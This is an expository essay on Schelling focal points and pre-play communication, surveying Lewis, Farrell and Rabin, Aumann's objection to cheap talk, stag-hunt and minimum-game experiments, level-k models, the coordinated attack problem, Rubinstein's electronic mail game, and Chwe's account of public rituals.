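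These cases are evidence against treating silence as part of how focal points work. Postema (2008), in *Salience Reasoning*, draws a similar conclusion about conventions. He argues that any publicly available rule will do if it assigns each party an action and focuses their expectations, even if nobody has followed it before. The opening premise is therefore true only if it means that focal points work through mutual expectation, without requiring that expectation to arise in silence.

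### Whether salience becomes idle

Talk gives people a new basis for their expectations only if they believe what they hear. *The Prototypical Negotiation Game*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of two friends in New York who can phone each other. One is at the Central Park zoo, the other is in Chinatown, and each wants to walk as little as possible. They could agree to meet halfway, but each can shorten his own walk by lying about where he is. If both foresee this, neither believes the other, and they have to settle on a place that doesn't depend on where either claims to be.

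The essay concludes that focal points matter in practice because people lack trust, not because they lack a way to communicate. This seems too strong, because Schelling's lost couple presumably trusted each other and had no phone. But the essay's example does show that people can talk freely and still find what they hear useless.

Even when people believe a message, it relies on earlier coordination, since "booth" means a booth only because English speakers expect each other to use the word that way. Lewis discusses an old difficulty he takes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, that people can't have created language by agreement because they would have needed a language to agree in. He answers that conventions can grow without agreement, out of the same kind of mutual expectation that salience and precedent produce. If he is right, talk ultimately depends on salience. But this concerns how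 words got their meanings long ago, so someone could accept it and still think that salience plays no part in today's phone call.

Salience matters more directly when somebody decides what to propose. Governments considered many formulas for sharing the costs of UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s. According to Schelling, they settled on a flat 1 per cent of gross national product, which is a simple, round figure. The United States also preferred this formula, so its simplicity may not fully explain the choice. But delegates who can discuss any formula still have to expect each other to stop somewhere, and a figure such as 1.07 per cent gives them no obvious reason to stop there.

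People also use salience to interpret vague messages. One commenter on *The Prototypical Negotiation Game* had seen people agree to meet at Penn Station in New York and then miss each other because they guessed different spots. The station is huge and has at least two plausible places to meet. Another commenter says he tells people to meet "at the Schelling point" when he means the information booth at Grand Central, and usually nobody asks where that is. He is asking them to go wherever they would expect each other to go, which would be useless if no place stood out.

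Salience and habit matter again when people can no longer talk. For about a decade, the telephone system in Oberlin, Ohio, where Lewis grew up, cut off every local call after three minutes. Two people could discuss during the call who should ring back, but after the cut they had to act separately, and if both rang or both waited, they stayed disconnected. Residents settled on a rule that the original caller rings back. They told newcomers about it, or newcomers picked it up, and it kept working until the system stopped cutting off calls.

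Some made-up figures show how salience can act as a backup for a message. Suppose that one text message in five never arrives, and the sender doesn't find out. A person who hears nothing goes to the booth 60 per cent of the time and to a side entrance 5 per cent of the time. If the sender proposes the booth and goes there, the two meet with probability

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92.

If she proposes the side entrance, they meet with probability

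0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81.

Lewis similarly argues that several expectations can support one choice. A player may expect her partner to go to the booth, and may also expect him to expect her there. Each expectation gives her a reason to go, and when they all favour the same place, her choice is "strongly, because redundantly, justified". Lewis is writing about expectations of different orders, but the same seems true of expectations from different sources. A couple who agree to meet at the booth, and would have gone there anyway, have two reasons to expect each other there.

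If a message is clear, believed and certain to arrive, and the sender picked the place at random, then the message coordinates the players and salience plays no part. Even in this case, which suits the argument best, it proves only the explanatory claim. The functional claim also requires that messages coordinate people less well than salience did. Whether they do has to be tested by experiment, and the answer may depend on whether the players want the same outcome.

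### From agreement to convention

Lewis describes three sources of the expectations that people need in order to coordinate: agreement, salience and precedent. He regards agreement as an unusually good way of producing mutual expectations, not as an alternative to them. When two people arrange to meet tomorrow, each sees evidence of where the other intends to go and sees the other taking in the same evidence. They may be able to extend this reasoning by another step or two.

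Lewis thinks two people can coordinate without promising anything. It is enough for each to state a present intention, even if both keep the right to change their minds. Each then goes to the agreed place because the other will probably be there, which is also why people go to a focal point. Cheap talk of this kind changes the source of that expectation, but people still coordinate by acting on it.

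A serious promise is different because it changes the payoffs. Take the heads-or-tails game with a prize of 1, and suppose that a player has promised heads and would feel a loss of 2 if she broke her word. Heads now brings her 1 if her partner chooses heads and 0 if he chooses tails. Tails brings her −2 or −1 in the same two cases. She does better with heads whatever he does, and if he knows about the promise, he will choose heads too, so they are certain to match. Lewis says that such a promise gets rid of the coordination problem rather than solving it. This is probably the clearest case in which talk makes a focal point unnecessary.

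Repetition changes the reasons for a choice again. Lewis imagines two people who have to meet every week. At first they make an appointment each time. After some weeks, one just says "See you here next week", and eventually neither mentions it. They keep going to the same place because that's where they have been meeting.

In a longer example, four campers keep searching the same ground for firewood, so they agree that Morgan will look to the north, Jones to the east, Owen to the south and Griffith to the west. At first each keeps to his direction because he promised. Over the years they forget the agreement, and Morgan is replaced by Thomas, who never promised anything or heard that anyone had. All four still go their separate ways, because each expects the others to and wants ground to himself. Lewis says that the regularity becomes a convention as the promises lose their force. In his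 first rough definition, a convention is a regularity that everyone keeps to, expects the others to keep to, and prefers to keep to if the others do. His later version adds that some other regularity would have served as well, and that all this is common knowledge, though some philosophers reject the common knowledge condition.

People can therefore choose an option by talking, and it can later become focal without further talk. The weekly meeting place is now salient because there is a precedent for meeting there, and it doesn't matter to Lewis whether luck, agreement or salience first brought the two people there. Conventions also tend to acquire some moral force. Somebody who stops turning up disappoints people who relied on her, and they may reproach or distrust her for it.

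### When the answer is public

Another kind of talk reports what people usually choose, without telling anyone in particular where to meet. *The Prototypical Negotiation Game* asks readers where they would go to meet somebody in New York without any prior arrangement. It then tells them that the most popular answer is the Empire State Building at noon, and asks, "Does that change your answer?"

The essay doesn't test this, but one can work out when it should. Suppose that a reader thinks 60 per cent of people would go to Grand Central if they had never heard the claim, and that nobody would go to the Empire State Building. She also thinks that a share *s* of possible partners have heard the claim and will follow it. She should switch to the Empire State Building when

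*s* > 0.6(1 − *s*), that is, when *s* > 0.375.

So the claim could easily change what she does when she is meeting another reader of the essay, but it should hardly affect her when she is meeting a stranger. This holds whether or not the claim was originally true. If enough readers believe the others will act on it, they make it true among themselves.

Several commenters didn't accept the essay's choice of the Empire State Building. One pointed out that Schelling's respondents had chosen Grand Central, and that two people could easily miss each other in a building as large as the Empire State. Meeting on the observation deck narrows the search, but admission costs about $30. Another commenter would be "pretty shocked" if anybody went there. Readers who have followed the whole exchange now have two answers to choose from, so two of them might be less likely to meet than two people who had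 read only the essay or only Schelling.

Schelling himself published Grand Central as a focal point. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution listed possible answers to which place in New York would be focal now. One was that the station clock still is, but only because of Schelling. *Focal points, culture, and cities (with some fun)* (2015), another blog post, attributes this view to the economist Tyler Cowen and doubts it, because most people have never heard of Schelling. If Cowen's suggestion were right, the explanatory claim would be true of Grand Central and the functional claim false. People would go there because they had read that others do, and they would still meet.

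Schelling's own experience doesn't support the suggestion, at least for students. In a 2005 interview with the Richmond Fed, he said that students now "almost never" give that answer. He attributed the change to students' habits, which is a simpler explanation than that publishing the answer had spoiled it. Most students in New England in the 1950s attended single-sex colleges, so couples often met in New York, at the station where their trains came in. The students he asked later had no such habit. He didn't say whether they had read his book.

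In some games, publishing the popular choice should make people abandon it. The campers looking for firewood each want a direction that nobody else has taken. If they had no agreement and heard that most people go north, each would have a reason to go somewhere else. But people have this reason only when they want to differ, and the two visitors to New York want to be in the same place.

### Disputes over the word

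On online forums, many people use "Schelling point" for options they have discussed openly. *Avoiding Jargon Confusion*, another LessWrong post, gives a firsthand account of this change. When arranging to meet in a park, people first said things like "the central fountain is the Schelling point" partly as a joke, but the fountain was also where they would probably have gone without any arrangement. Later they used the term for any place they had decided to meet, and it became hard to tell who knew its original meaning.

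The main complaint about the looser use is that listeners can't tell whether a speaker means "the place we would all have guessed" or "the place we picked", so careful speakers have to add an explanation every time. One commenter on the post doesn't see why this matters, since experts can go on using the strict sense among themselves. Another argues that the first definition of a term is seldom the most useful one, and that a community does well to let the meaning shift. This commenter's example is "infohazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined broadly enough to cover any true information that could do harm in the wrong hands. Most people now use it for information that harms whoever learns it, which the commenter thinks is an improvement.

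Loosening the definition somewhat seems useful. Melting Asphalt's *Schelling Points* (2016) quotes the definition that requires an absence of communication, but notes that people often settle on such points even when they could agree on something else by talking, especially in large political processes with many parties. A term that ruled this out would exclude much of what Schelling wrote about. But if the term covers every place that people have agreed on, it means nothing more than "the place we agreed on".

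The gap is wider in politics. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* keeps close to the strict sense, imagining participants who try to give the same answer to a moral question by working out what a very diverse population of intelligent beings would converge on. *Schelling points in the AGI policy space* uses "Schelling policy" for positions that people might rally around. One is that a single organisation should be allowed to build artificial general intelligence, a policy the author reports not having seen anybody discuss. It might become focal if enough people took it up, but until then it is a proposal. Calling it a Schelling policy suggests that people already expect each other to settle on it, when the proposer may be the only person who has thought of it.

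## Talk between players who want the same outcome

Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together. Their town has three good restaurants and a diner at the railway station. Meeting at a good restaurant is worth 3 to each of them, and meeting at the diner is worth 1. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, suppose that the diner is the local focal point, where people go if they have agreed to meet but forgotten to say where. If Susan and Roberto couldn't talk, they would probably both go to the diner. But they can talk, so Susan says "I'm off to Eatery 2", one of the good restaurants, and they both go there.

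Her remark stops them from defaulting to the diner, and each of them gains 2. Farrell and Rabin think this is typical, because a focal point rarely suits the occasion people need it for. Grand Central at noon, for example, is inconvenient for most visitors to New York. They also find it surprising that introductions to game theory pay so much attention to silent coordination, since small groups can usually talk. The gain from talking does, however, depend on Roberto believing Susan.

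### When a message deserves belief

Farrell and Rabin give two tests for a message about what the speaker will do. The message is self-committing if a speaker who expects the listener to believe it wants to do what she said. It is self-signalling if she wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true.

Susan's message passes both tests. If she thinks Roberto believes her, she expects him at Eatery 2 and wants to go there herself. If she were going to Eatery 3, she would gain nothing by sending him to Eatery 2. The same is true of a message announcing "heads" in the heads-or-tails game, or any other equilibrium in a pure coordination game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to be friendly fails both tests. The speaker does better by breaking it, and she would like the other player to be friendly whatever she plans to do.

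If it is common knowledge that people believe messages that pass both tests, Susan can be sure of a payoff of 3 by naming a good restaurant, so she will name one. In theory, Roberto could still treat her words as noise, as in a babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin reply that people start from what words usually mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it, and that people who refuse to do even this tend to end up eating alone.

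When both people make proposals at once, the proposals may conflict. If Susan says "Eatery 2" while Roberto says "Eatery 3", each message is credible by itself, but they still don't know where to meet. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people on a pavement who keep stepping aside in the same direction. If Susan and Roberto each name one of the three good restaurants at random, they agree one time in three. Over four rounds, the probability that they agree at least once is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80 per cent. Since neither minds giving way, they can get as close to certainty as they like by continuing to talk.

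### Aumann's objection

In the stag hunt, a message can pass one test and fail the other. In Myerson's version, "I will be friendly" is self-committing because, if the speaker's partner believes her and is friendly, she gets 5 by keeping her word and 4 by breaking it.

But the promise isn't self-signalling. A speaker who has already decided to be aggressive gets 4 if her partner is friendly and only 2 if he isn't, so she too wants him to believe she will be friendly.

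Robert Aumann made this objection in 1990, using a game with the same structure. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes his conclusion that an agreement on the better outcome "conveys no information about what the players will do". Because of this argument, Harsanyi stopped selecting an equilibrium on the grounds that it is better for everybody, and relied only on risk dominance. In a game like this, risk dominance favours the choice that does better against a partner who is equally likely to do either thing. Here that choice is aggression, which averages 3 against such a partner, while friendliness averages 2.5.

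How much a promise tells the listener depends on how many aggressive speakers are willing to lie. Suppose he thinks that half of all speakers intend to be friendly, and that they all say so. If a share *λ* of the aggressive speakers also say so, the chance that a speaker who promises friendliness means it is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*λ*) = 1 / (1 + *λ*).

If all the aggressive speakers lie, the chance that the speaker will be friendly is still one half, so the listener learns nothing from the promise, as Aumann says. But the listener needs only a two-thirds chance to be friendly himself, and he has that if no more than half of the aggressive speakers lie.

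Farrell replied in 1988, before Aumann had published the argument, that it depends on when the speaker chooses her action. Aumann's argument is compelling if she chooses first and then picks the words that best serve her choice. But she may speak before choosing. If she has promised to be friendly and thinks her partner believes her, she has a reason to be friendly that she may not have had before. Farrell considered this second case unclear. Farrell and Rabin also acknowledge that Aumann's objection has force, but suspect that talk will do a lot to help the players reach the better outcome.

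Charness points out that both positions are consistent. Speakers do best to keep their promises if listeners believe them, but have no reason to if listeners don't. We can't tell from theory which happens when real people talk.

### One message or two

In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues compared games played in silence with games where one or both players could send a message. In the game most like a stag hunt, option A paid 800 whatever the partner did. Option B paid 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise, so it was worth choosing only if the partner was at least 80 per cent likely to choose it too. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players chose B in none of the silent pairs, 53 per cent of the pairs where one player could send a message, and about 90 per cent of those where both could.

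A message from the partner reassures a player that the risk is worth taking. If only one player sends a message, she gets no such reassurance and has to trust that her message has worked. This is probably why messages from both players helped more than a message from one. But in a different type of game with an extra "cooperative" option, Cooper and colleagues found that two-way messages did not always reduce the number of failures.

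These payoffs don't really test Aumann's objection, because a player who intends to choose A gets 800 either way and has no reason to mislead her partner. Clark, Kay and Sefton later added a reason by making A pay 900 if the partner chose B and 700 if he chose A. According to Charness, 81 per cent of messages in that version promised B, but players chose it only 42 per cent of the time. Even when both had promised B, they chose it only half the time, compared with 96 per cent when Clark and colleagues used the payoffs from the earlier experiment. Aumann was right that a motive to mislead makes promises less reliable, but wrong that they would have no effect, since players who couldn't send messages chose B only 19 per cent of the time.

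### Speaking before or after choosing

Charness tested Farrell's reply directly in an experiment with 252 people in Barcelona. Each session had ten rounds, with new random pairs in each. When he allowed messages, one randomly chosen player in each pair marked a paper form that began "I intend to play".

He used three versions of the stag hunt. Players got 90 each if both cooperated and 70 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. Cooperating was worthwhile only if a player thought her partner was at least two-thirds likely to cooperate in the version where a lone cooperator got 50, or at least seven-eighths likely in the version where a lone cooperator got 0.

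When senders marked the message before choosing an action, 95 per cent promised to cooperate, and 94 per cent of those kept the promise. Both players cooperated in 86 per cent of pairs, compared with 16 per cent when nobody could send a message. The results were almost the same in the harsher versions.

Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of form, to check whether people had kept their promises only because they had put them in writing. In this game, 79 per cent of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of them did. Both players cooperated in 2 of 90 pairs. So the participants were willing to break a written promise when breaking it paid.

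Charness then reversed the order, using the middle version of the stag hunt. Senders handed in their choices before they wrote their messages, and the receivers knew this. Both players now cooperated in only 38 per cent of pairs. Of the 85 senders who had chosen to cooperate, 84 said so. Of the 95 who had chosen to defect, 63 claimed to have cooperated, while about a third admitted defecting. A claim to have cooperated therefore raised the chance that the sender had done so from 47 per cent to 57, but a receiver in this version needed a chance of about 86 per cent for cooperating to be the better choice.

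Charness paired players within groups of six, and cooperation after a promise varied widely between groups. Senders and receivers in one group cooperated every time after a promise, while those in another did so in 3 of 46 choices. With only six groups, this treatment did not differ significantly from the one without messages on his most cautious statistical test, although it did differ significantly from the one in which the message came first.

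Charness sees no obvious theoretical reason for the order of message and choice to matter, since the receiver can't see the sender's choice in either case. He suggests that a message about a choice already made draws attention to the sender's motive for lying. The results fit Farrell's distinction well, since messages worked much better when they could still influence the sender's choice than when they could only report it.

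*When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (Ellingsen and Östling, 2010) reviews two other stag-hunt experiments, one by Duffy and Feltovich and one by Burton, Loomes and Sefton. The table shows how often both players chose the option that was best for both. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Experiment | No messages | One player sends | Both send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 0% | 53% | about 90% |
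| Clark, Kay and Sefton, with similar payoffs | 2% | – | 70% |
| Clark, Kay and Sefton, with a motive to mislead | – | – | 19% |
| Charness, message before choice | 16% | 86% | – |
| Charness, message after choice | 13% | 38% | – |
| Duffy and Feltovich | 61% | 84% | – |
| Burton, Loomes and Sefton | – | 52% | 34% |

In every row that allows the comparison, players did better with messages than in silence. It is much less clear whether two messages are better than one, since Burton and colleagues found the opposite of Cooper and colleagues. The payoffs can't explain all the differences in results. When Charness gave people in Barcelona the payoffs that create a motive to mislead, but let only one player in each pair send a written message, both players cooperated in 84 per cent of pairs. His possible explanations include that simultaneous messages are harder to interpret and that people may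 trust a written note more than a signal on a screen.

### Groups of nine

Players in a larger group can't rely on one partner's word. Farrell suggested that if everyone's announcements form an equilibrium, that equilibrium becomes a focal point, which people then follow. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, tested whether messages help groups of nine coordinate.

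Each player chose a whole number from 1 to 7. In the minimum game, the payoff depended on the player's own number and the lowest number in the group. Each player earned $1.30 for the round if everybody chose 7 and $0.70 if everybody chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. In the median game, the payoff depended on the player's own number and the group's middle number, so one low choice had little effect on the others' payoffs. Each session lasted eight rounds. In some sessions, every player sent a number as a message before each round, and everybody saw how many players had sent each number.

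The minimum game is a stag hunt in which one person can spoil the outcome for eight others. If each of the nine independently has a 90 per cent chance of choosing 7, all nine will choose it only 39 per cent of the time. Aumann's objection applies here too, because most players gain and none lose when the others choose higher numbers. In the median game, a player who plans to choose 4 would like the median to be 5, but not 7, so she has less reason to exaggerate the number she plans to choose.

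| Game | Silent sessions in which most players ended on 7 | Sessions with messages in which most players ended on 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Minimum | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Without messages, about 80 per cent of players in the minimum game chose 7 in the first round. In three of the four sessions somebody chose 1, and the others soon lowered their numbers. Messages didn't raise the share choosing 7 in the first round, so their main effect was to keep players from lowering their numbers afterwards. In the median game, messages raised the first-round share choosing 7 from 29 to 54 per cent.

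Earnings are a better measure of success in the minimum game than whether a majority chose 7, because one low choice is enough to hurt everybody. Players earned about $4.40 on average over the eight rounds in the game's silent sessions and about $7.60 in its sessions with messages, out of a possible $10.40. In one session with messages everybody earned the full amount, but in another the average was only $3.90, less than in any silent session.

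Most players told the truth. In the first round of the minimum game, 86 per cent of those who announced 7 went on to choose it. In the two sessions where the majority did not end on 7, many players announced 7 and then chose a lower number. Blume and Ortmann think messages can lose their meaning in this way when players see the results keep falling short of the announcements. Other players in these sessions announced the safe number and then chose it, although nobody gains by warning the others. Perhaps they didn't want to mislead the other players.

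### When level-k reasoning predicts harm

Ellingsen and Östling apply level-k theory to messages to explain why promises work in the stag hunt. In their model, the imagined level-0 player chooses at random and truthfully announces her choice. Players at higher levels also tell the truth unless they gain by lying.

Without messages, level-1 players in Myerson's game play aggressively because they expect their partner to choose at random. Players at higher levels also play aggressively.

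When one player can send a message, a level-1 sender expects her partner to ignore it, so she is aggressive and says so. A level-1 receiver believes the message and makes the same choice. A level-2 sender expects a receiver like this, so she promises to be friendly and keeps her word. A level-2 receiver expects to hear "aggressive", but if he hears "friendly", he assumes it came from an honest level-0 sender and is friendly too. Two players at level 2 or higher therefore always reach the better outcome.

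This answers Aumann, but only under the assumption about honesty. Ellingsen and Östling acknowledge that without it, messages would have no effect in their model. The assumption seems reasonable, given that a third of the defectors in Barcelona admitted defecting even though a lie might have helped them.

Ellingsen and Östling also prove that talk helps in any two-player game with one outcome that both players strictly prefer to every other. If both think at least two steps ahead, they always reach that outcome, whether one of them speaks or both do. In one such game, devised by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, the best outcome gives each player 5, but in some mismatches each player loses 50. Players have to think five steps ahead to reach the best outcome in silence, but only two if they can talk.

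A message can help even when players who were certain of each other's rationality wouldn't need one. Suppose Roberto can take a safe 10 or try for 11, which he gets only if Susan makes the choice that is also better for her. Otherwise he gets nothing. If he were certain that she was rational, he would try for 11. But he has to be more than 10/11 sure that she will make that choice to take the risk, so he might well like to hear her say what she will do.

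In some games, however, the model predicts that talk will make coordination worse. The oddest case is High and Low, a game in which matching on High pays each player 10 and matching on Low pays each 1. Two silent level-1 players both choose High. If both can send messages, each plans to follow whatever message she receives. Neither knows what she will do, so each announces High or Low at random, and they mismatch half the time. It's hard to imagine real people announcing Low, but contradictory messages can confuse people who would have coordinated without them.

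Deception is a more convincing reason for talk to do harm. In the next game, only player 1 can send a message.

| Deception game | Player 2: Y | Player 2: Z |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: W | 3, 2 | 4, 0 |
| Player 1: X | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

Player 1 does better with W whatever player 2 does, and player 2's best reply to W is Y. If they can't talk, everybody above level 0 plays this equilibrium. If player 1 can send a message, a level-2 player 1 announces X, hoping that player 2 will choose Z, and then plays W to get 4. Player 2 gets nothing unless he thinks far enough ahead to ignore the message.

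The two players no longer want the same outcome here, and talk hurts because the speaker is tempted to lie to get an outcome she prefers to the equilibrium. *Price competition, level-k theory and communication* (Wengström, 2008) found evidence of this kind of lying in a pricing experiment, apparently to fool players whom the liars expected to reason less than they did.

The model describes people playing a game for the first time, but participants in most of the experiments played repeatedly, so the evidence tests it only loosely. Burton, Loomes and Sefton recorded some players' complete plans, and the most common was to promise to cooperate and then do so only if the other player had promised too. According to Ellingsen and Östling, level-k theory predicts that only half of level-1 players will plan this, while the cognitive hierarchy version predicts that nearly everybody at higher levels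 will.

### Recommendations from outsiders

A mediator or lawmaker can also name an option without playing the game. Aumann's objection doesn't apply to such a person in its original form, because someone who tells two players to be friendly has no aggressive plan of her own to hide. She could still have another reason to mislead them, such as profiting from their quarrels.

*A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford 1998) describes a model by Farrell in which one player suggests what everyone should do. The others believe the suggestion if following it would be rational for everyone who believed it, and ignore it otherwise. A suggestion that tells each player exactly what to do is therefore believed only if it is an equilibrium. The same test also makes sense when the suggestion comes from an outsider instead of a player.

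By this test, people should ignore a recommendation to be friendly in a prisoner's dilemma played once. They should also ignore a recommendation for the first player in a stag hunt to be friendly and the second to be aggressive, because the first player would get 0 by obeying and could get 2 by being aggressive too.

Even when a recommendation passes the test, each player has to expect the other to follow it. Suppose that 40 per cent of players in Myerson's stag hunt would be friendly without any advice. An outsider then publicly recommends friendliness, and a share *f* of players obey while the rest do what they would have done without the advice. The chance of meeting a friendly partner is *f* + 0.4(1 − *f*), which reaches two-thirds when *f* is about 0.44. If players expect at least that share of others to obey, those who would have ignored the advice also do best by being friendly.

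Players may ignore bad advice when the better option is also the safer one, but follow it when the better option is risky. If an outsider recommends Low in the game of High and Low, a player should obey only if she is at least 10/11 sure that her partner will. If the outsider recommends aggression in the stag hunt, she should obey if she thinks there is more than a one-third chance that her partner will.

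It may also matter whether a message announces a plan or makes a request. A player who says "I plan to be friendly" tells her partner something about her own choice, if he believes her, while an outsider can only say what she wants the players to do. Ellingsen and Östling expect requests to work differently from announcements, because a level-1 player has no reason to care what a level-0 player wants. A request would work only if people believed that others would comply with it. The mediator in Schelling's bargaining puzzle apparently created that belief by telling each player that the other was getting the same suggestion.

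Laws can coordinate people in the same way. Once a law requires everybody to drive on the left, each driver has a reason to obey even on a road without police, since the other drivers will be on the left too. A speed limit is different, because a driver in a hurry may prefer to speed even when everybody else obeys. Fines also change the payoffs, so obedience alone doesn't show that people are using a law as a focal point.

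## Who hears the message: public, private, unreliable and overheard talk

When the law requires everyone to drive on the left, each driver can assume that the others know it. Two people exchanging messages can't always make that assumption. In most stag hunt experiments on promises, every message arrived and both players knew that it had. Outside the laboratory, a message can get lost without the sender finding out, or the wrong person may hear it.

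### Saying what everyone already knows

An announcement can matter even if it tells nobody a new fact. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) illustrates this with an old puzzle about muddy children. Suppose that Alice and Bob have muddy foreheads and the other children are clean. Each child can see every forehead except their own. The children's father says that at least one of them has a muddy forehead, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that their own forehead is muddy.

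Alice and Bob both knew this already, because each can see the other's mud. They both answer "no" to the first question. Alice then reasons that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have known that the father meant him. Since Bob said "no", she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer "yes" to the second question.

If the father had said nothing, the children could never have worked this out. Alice knew that somebody was muddy, but she didn't know that Bob knew it, so she would have learned nothing from his "no". Telling each child the same thing privately wouldn't have helped, because they needed to hear it together.

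### Two generals and a messenger

Common knowledge is much harder to create with messages that may not arrive. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone, so neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

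General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know it arrived, so B sends the messenger back with a confirmation. Now B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. Each successful trip adds one level of knowledge.

| Messages delivered | What the last one adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | B knows the plan |
| 2 | A knows that B knows the plan |
| 3 | B knows that A knows that B knows the plan |
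| 4 | A knows that B knows that A knows that B knows the plan |

No number of messenger trips can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose the generals had a plan that guaranteed one after five delivered messages, and that no smaller number would be enough. Whoever sends the fifth message attacks without learning whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that they attack together, the other general must attack even if it doesn't arrive. Four messages would therefore be enough, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument removes the fourth message, then the third, until B has to attack without having heard of any plan.

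*A computer scientist looks at game theory* divides the result into two theorems. The first is that if delivery is uncertain in this way, a message's arrival can never become common knowledge. The second is that if a plan guarantees that the generals attack together, the attack must be common knowledge between them when it happens.

This claim depends heavily on the word "guarantees." If the messenger gets through nine times in ten, A could send him once and attack anyway, and B could attack if the message arrives. They would then attack together nine times in ten. Many generals might accept those odds, so the problem may seem to come only from an unreasonable demand for certainty.

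### The electronic mail game

In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) showed that coordination can fail even when players are willing to take risks. *Rubinstein's Proof*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, works through a version in which two players, Lizzi and Joanna, each choose A or B.

The day is ordinary with probability 0.51 and special with probability 0.49. On an ordinary day, each player gets 2 if both choose A. On a special day, each player gets 2 if both choose B, while a player who chooses A gets 0 whatever the other does. On either kind of day, a player who chooses B while the other chooses A loses 4.

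Only Lizzi knows which kind of day it is. On a special day, her computer automatically sends Joanna a message. Joanna's computer confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing. Each player can see how many messages her own computer has sent. If one message in ten goes missing, an average of nine arrive before the exchange stops.

On a special day, a player who thinks her partner will choose B with probability *p* should choose B only if

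2*p* − 4(1 − *p*) ≥ 0, that is, if *p* ≥ 2/3.

The argument starts with the shortest exchanges:

1. If Lizzi's computer has sent nothing, she knows that the day is ordinary and chooses A.
2. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, either the day is ordinary (0.51) or it is special and the first message went missing (0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049). The chance that it is ordinary is 0.51/0.559, or about 91 per cent. Lizzi would then choose A, so Joanna does too.
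3. If Lizzi's computer has sent exactly one message, she knows that the day is special. Either her message went missing (0.1) or it arrived and the confirmation went missing (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that Joanna heard nothing is 0.1/0.19, or about 53 per cent, and in that case Joanna chooses A. The chance that Joanna chooses B is therefore at most 47 per cent, which is below two-thirds, so Lizzi chooses A.
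4. If Joanna's computer has sent exactly one message, she faces the same odds about whether Lizzi received it. She also chooses A.

The last step of this reasoning repeats without end. However many messages her computer has sent, a player thinks it slightly more likely that the last one was lost than that the reply was, because a reply can be lost only if the message arrived. This is true even if only one message in a million fails. Two rational players who have exchanged fifty confirmations will therefore both choose A even when both know that B would be better.

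The result depends on B being risky. If a player lost 1 instead of 4 by choosing B alone, B would be worth choosing with only a one-in-three chance that her partner chose it too, and the argument would fail at the third step.

The result also depends on the confirmations, and in this game the extra communication makes the players do worse. If Lizzi's computer sends one message and Joanna's never replies, Lizzi can choose B on every special day and Joanna can choose B whenever she gets the message. Lizzi then earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 on an average special day, which is better than the 0 she would get from A, and Joanna has no reason to depart from the plan either. But if Lizzi expects a reply and gets none, it is more likely that her message was lost, so she would choose A. Joanna has to allow for this when she decides, and the same reasoning applies to each further confirmation.

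### Why friends still manage to meet

The economist Ken Binmore objects that ordinary people routinely coordinate after a couple of messages. Alice texts Bob to suggest meeting at a coffee shop at noon, Bob replies "OK", and both turn up. Their agreement isn't common knowledge, because Bob never learns whether Alice saw his reply, but this doesn't bother either of them.

In 2001 Binmore and Larry Samuelson changed Rubinstein's game so that players could decide whether to send each confirmation. This version has many equilibria in which the players coordinate on the better outcome. In the simplest, one player proposes B, the other says "OK", and both choose B. In others, they choose B only after a long series of confirmations. Binmore compares these to dinner parties where host and guest keep assuring each other, all the way to the door, that it's fine to leave.

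It's less clear that this explains why Alice and Bob succeed. In *An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission*, Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012) tested several versions of the game in the laboratory. They found little evidence for Binmore and Samuelson's prediction that players would take more notice of messages if sending them was voluntary or costly, and in some cases they found the opposite. *Faulty Communication* concludes on theoretical grounds that Rubinstein's result holds with more realistic timing and more than two players, and that it may hold with voluntary messages too.

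A mediator who informs both players in the same way also helps. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) shows that the players can then coordinate on the risky option as long as messages rarely fail. Suppose a mediator tells Lizzi and Joanna separately about each special day, and each message has an independent one-in-ten chance of failing. A player who gets the message can be 90 per cent sure that her partner has it too, well above the two-thirds she needs. Neither has to wonder whether a confirmation arrived. Schelling's mediator put the two players in his bargaining puzzle in a similar position.

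Real people may also succeed because they don't follow the argument far enough to be discouraged by it. Alice would have to consider what Bob thinks she thinks about his reply, and few people reason that far when arranging to meet for coffee.

### Public events

People can avoid the chain of confirmations if they see or hear something together. The political scientist Michael Chwe uses this idea to explain public ceremonies in *Rational Ritual* (2001). He argues that a coronation, a parade or a mass meeting conveys its content to everyone present and also lets them see that the others are taking it in, so each person can expect the others to act on it.

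This helps explain features of rituals that would be wasteful if their only purpose was to inform people. People at a ceremony often repeat words they all know by heart. They learn nothing new from the words, but each person sees that the others know them too. Chwe also discusses meeting places where people sit in a circle facing inwards, so that each can see the others paying attention.

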